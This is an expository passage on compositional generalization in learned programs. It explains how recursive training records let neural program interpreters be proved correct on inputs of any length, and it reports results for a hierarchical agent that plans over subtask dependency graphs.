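In NPI's sorting program, a single call handled a whole sweep across the list, so the number of steps it had to get right grew with the list. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, removed this dependence on length by changing the training records so that programs call themselves. The new version of addition is:

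```
ADD
    if there are no digits left, stop
    ADD1      (add this column and carry if needed)
    LSHIFT    (move one column to the left)
    ADD
```

In the old version, a single call to `ADD` handles the whole sum. The network's internal state carries over from column to column, so by column 500 it may be unlike any state seen in training. In the new version, each call handles one column and starts with a blank state, so it has no information about how many columns came before.

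This makes it possible to prove that the learned program adds numbers of any length correctly, because what the network does during a call depends only on the two columns it reads, the current one and the next. The current column can hold 100 pairs of digits, with or without a carry, which makes 200 cases. For each case, the next column can hold another 100 pairs, and the current column determines the carry. That gives about 20,000 combinations, plus those where one or both numbers have ended. By contrast, there are about $10^{40}$ sums of two 20-digit numbers.

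A computer can run the network on all of these cases. Suppose this shows that the network always stops when there are no digits left, and otherwise always writes the right digit, carries correctly, moves left and calls `ADD`. Then the network correctly adds a sum with no columns. If it correctly adds every sum with $n$ columns, it also correctly adds every sum with $n+1$, because it handles the first column correctly and then has a sum with $n$ columns left. By induction, it adds every sum correctly.

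Cai and colleagues applied the method to addition, bubble sort, topological sort (putting items in an order that respects their dependencies) and quicksort. They report 100% accuracy on all valid inputs after training on very few examples. For bubble sort, they also compared two ways of adding recursion. In the first, only the main program calls itself, so a sweep across the list is still a single call whose length depends on the list. In the second, full recursion, each step of the sweep is also a separate call.

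The proof depends on three properties: every call starts fresh, takes a limited number of steps, and can read only a limited number of different inputs. The first two are choices about how programs call each other, so this is the clearest case of called parts doing something that a flat policy with a running memory can't. Most of the control tasks in this section lack the third property. A car's sensors, for example, return continuous values. Cai and colleagues say that recursion still simplifies such problems, but there may be infinitely many cases to check. For the racing program, Verma and colleagues could prove weaker properties from its formula, for example that the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 between steps if the engine speed has barely changed.

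The network also has to learn the recursion from records that already contain it, so someone must first know how to reduce the problem to a smaller one of the same kind. The method then guarantees that the network has learned this reduction correctly.

### New combinations of familiar parts

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies* (Sohn, Oh and Lee, 2018) changes the task structure, whereas longer numbers and larger maps keep it the same. The agent has ready-made options for subtasks such as picking up wood or making a pickaxe, and it receives a graph that lists each subtask's reward and prerequisites. For example, lighting a furnace requires firewood or coal. The agent has limited time and must choose which subtasks to do, and in what order.

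Sohn and colleagues first wrote a rule that needs no training. It scores a state by

$$\tilde U = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \sum_i r_i\,(x_i + \tilde e_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of subtask $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the agent has done it, and $\tilde e_i$ measures how nearly its requirements are met. The rule favours the subtask that would raise this score fastest. A pickaxe with no reward of its own can therefore come before a small immediate reward, because it brings several valuable subtasks within reach. They then trained a neural network to imitate the rule and improved it with reinforcement learning.

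The network trained on small graphs, and the tests used 2,000 new ones. On this scale, 0 is the score of an agent that picks available subtasks at random and 1 is the best possible:

| Test graphs | Trained network | Rule alone | Largest immediate reward first | Agent without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 13 subtasks (size used in training) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 4 layers, 15 subtasks | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
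| 5 layers, 16 subtasks | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 6 layers, 16 subtasks | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The network did well on graphs not used in training, without any further training. The agent in the last column scored much lower even though it could practise on each test graph, but it had to work out the dependencies by trial and error. The untrained rule achieved 80% to 88% of the network's score, so most of the network's lead over the agent came from having the graph.

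The options were the same in training and testing, so this experiment isolates the high-level policy. The network's score fell by more than a third with two more layers of dependencies, even though the options it called still worked.
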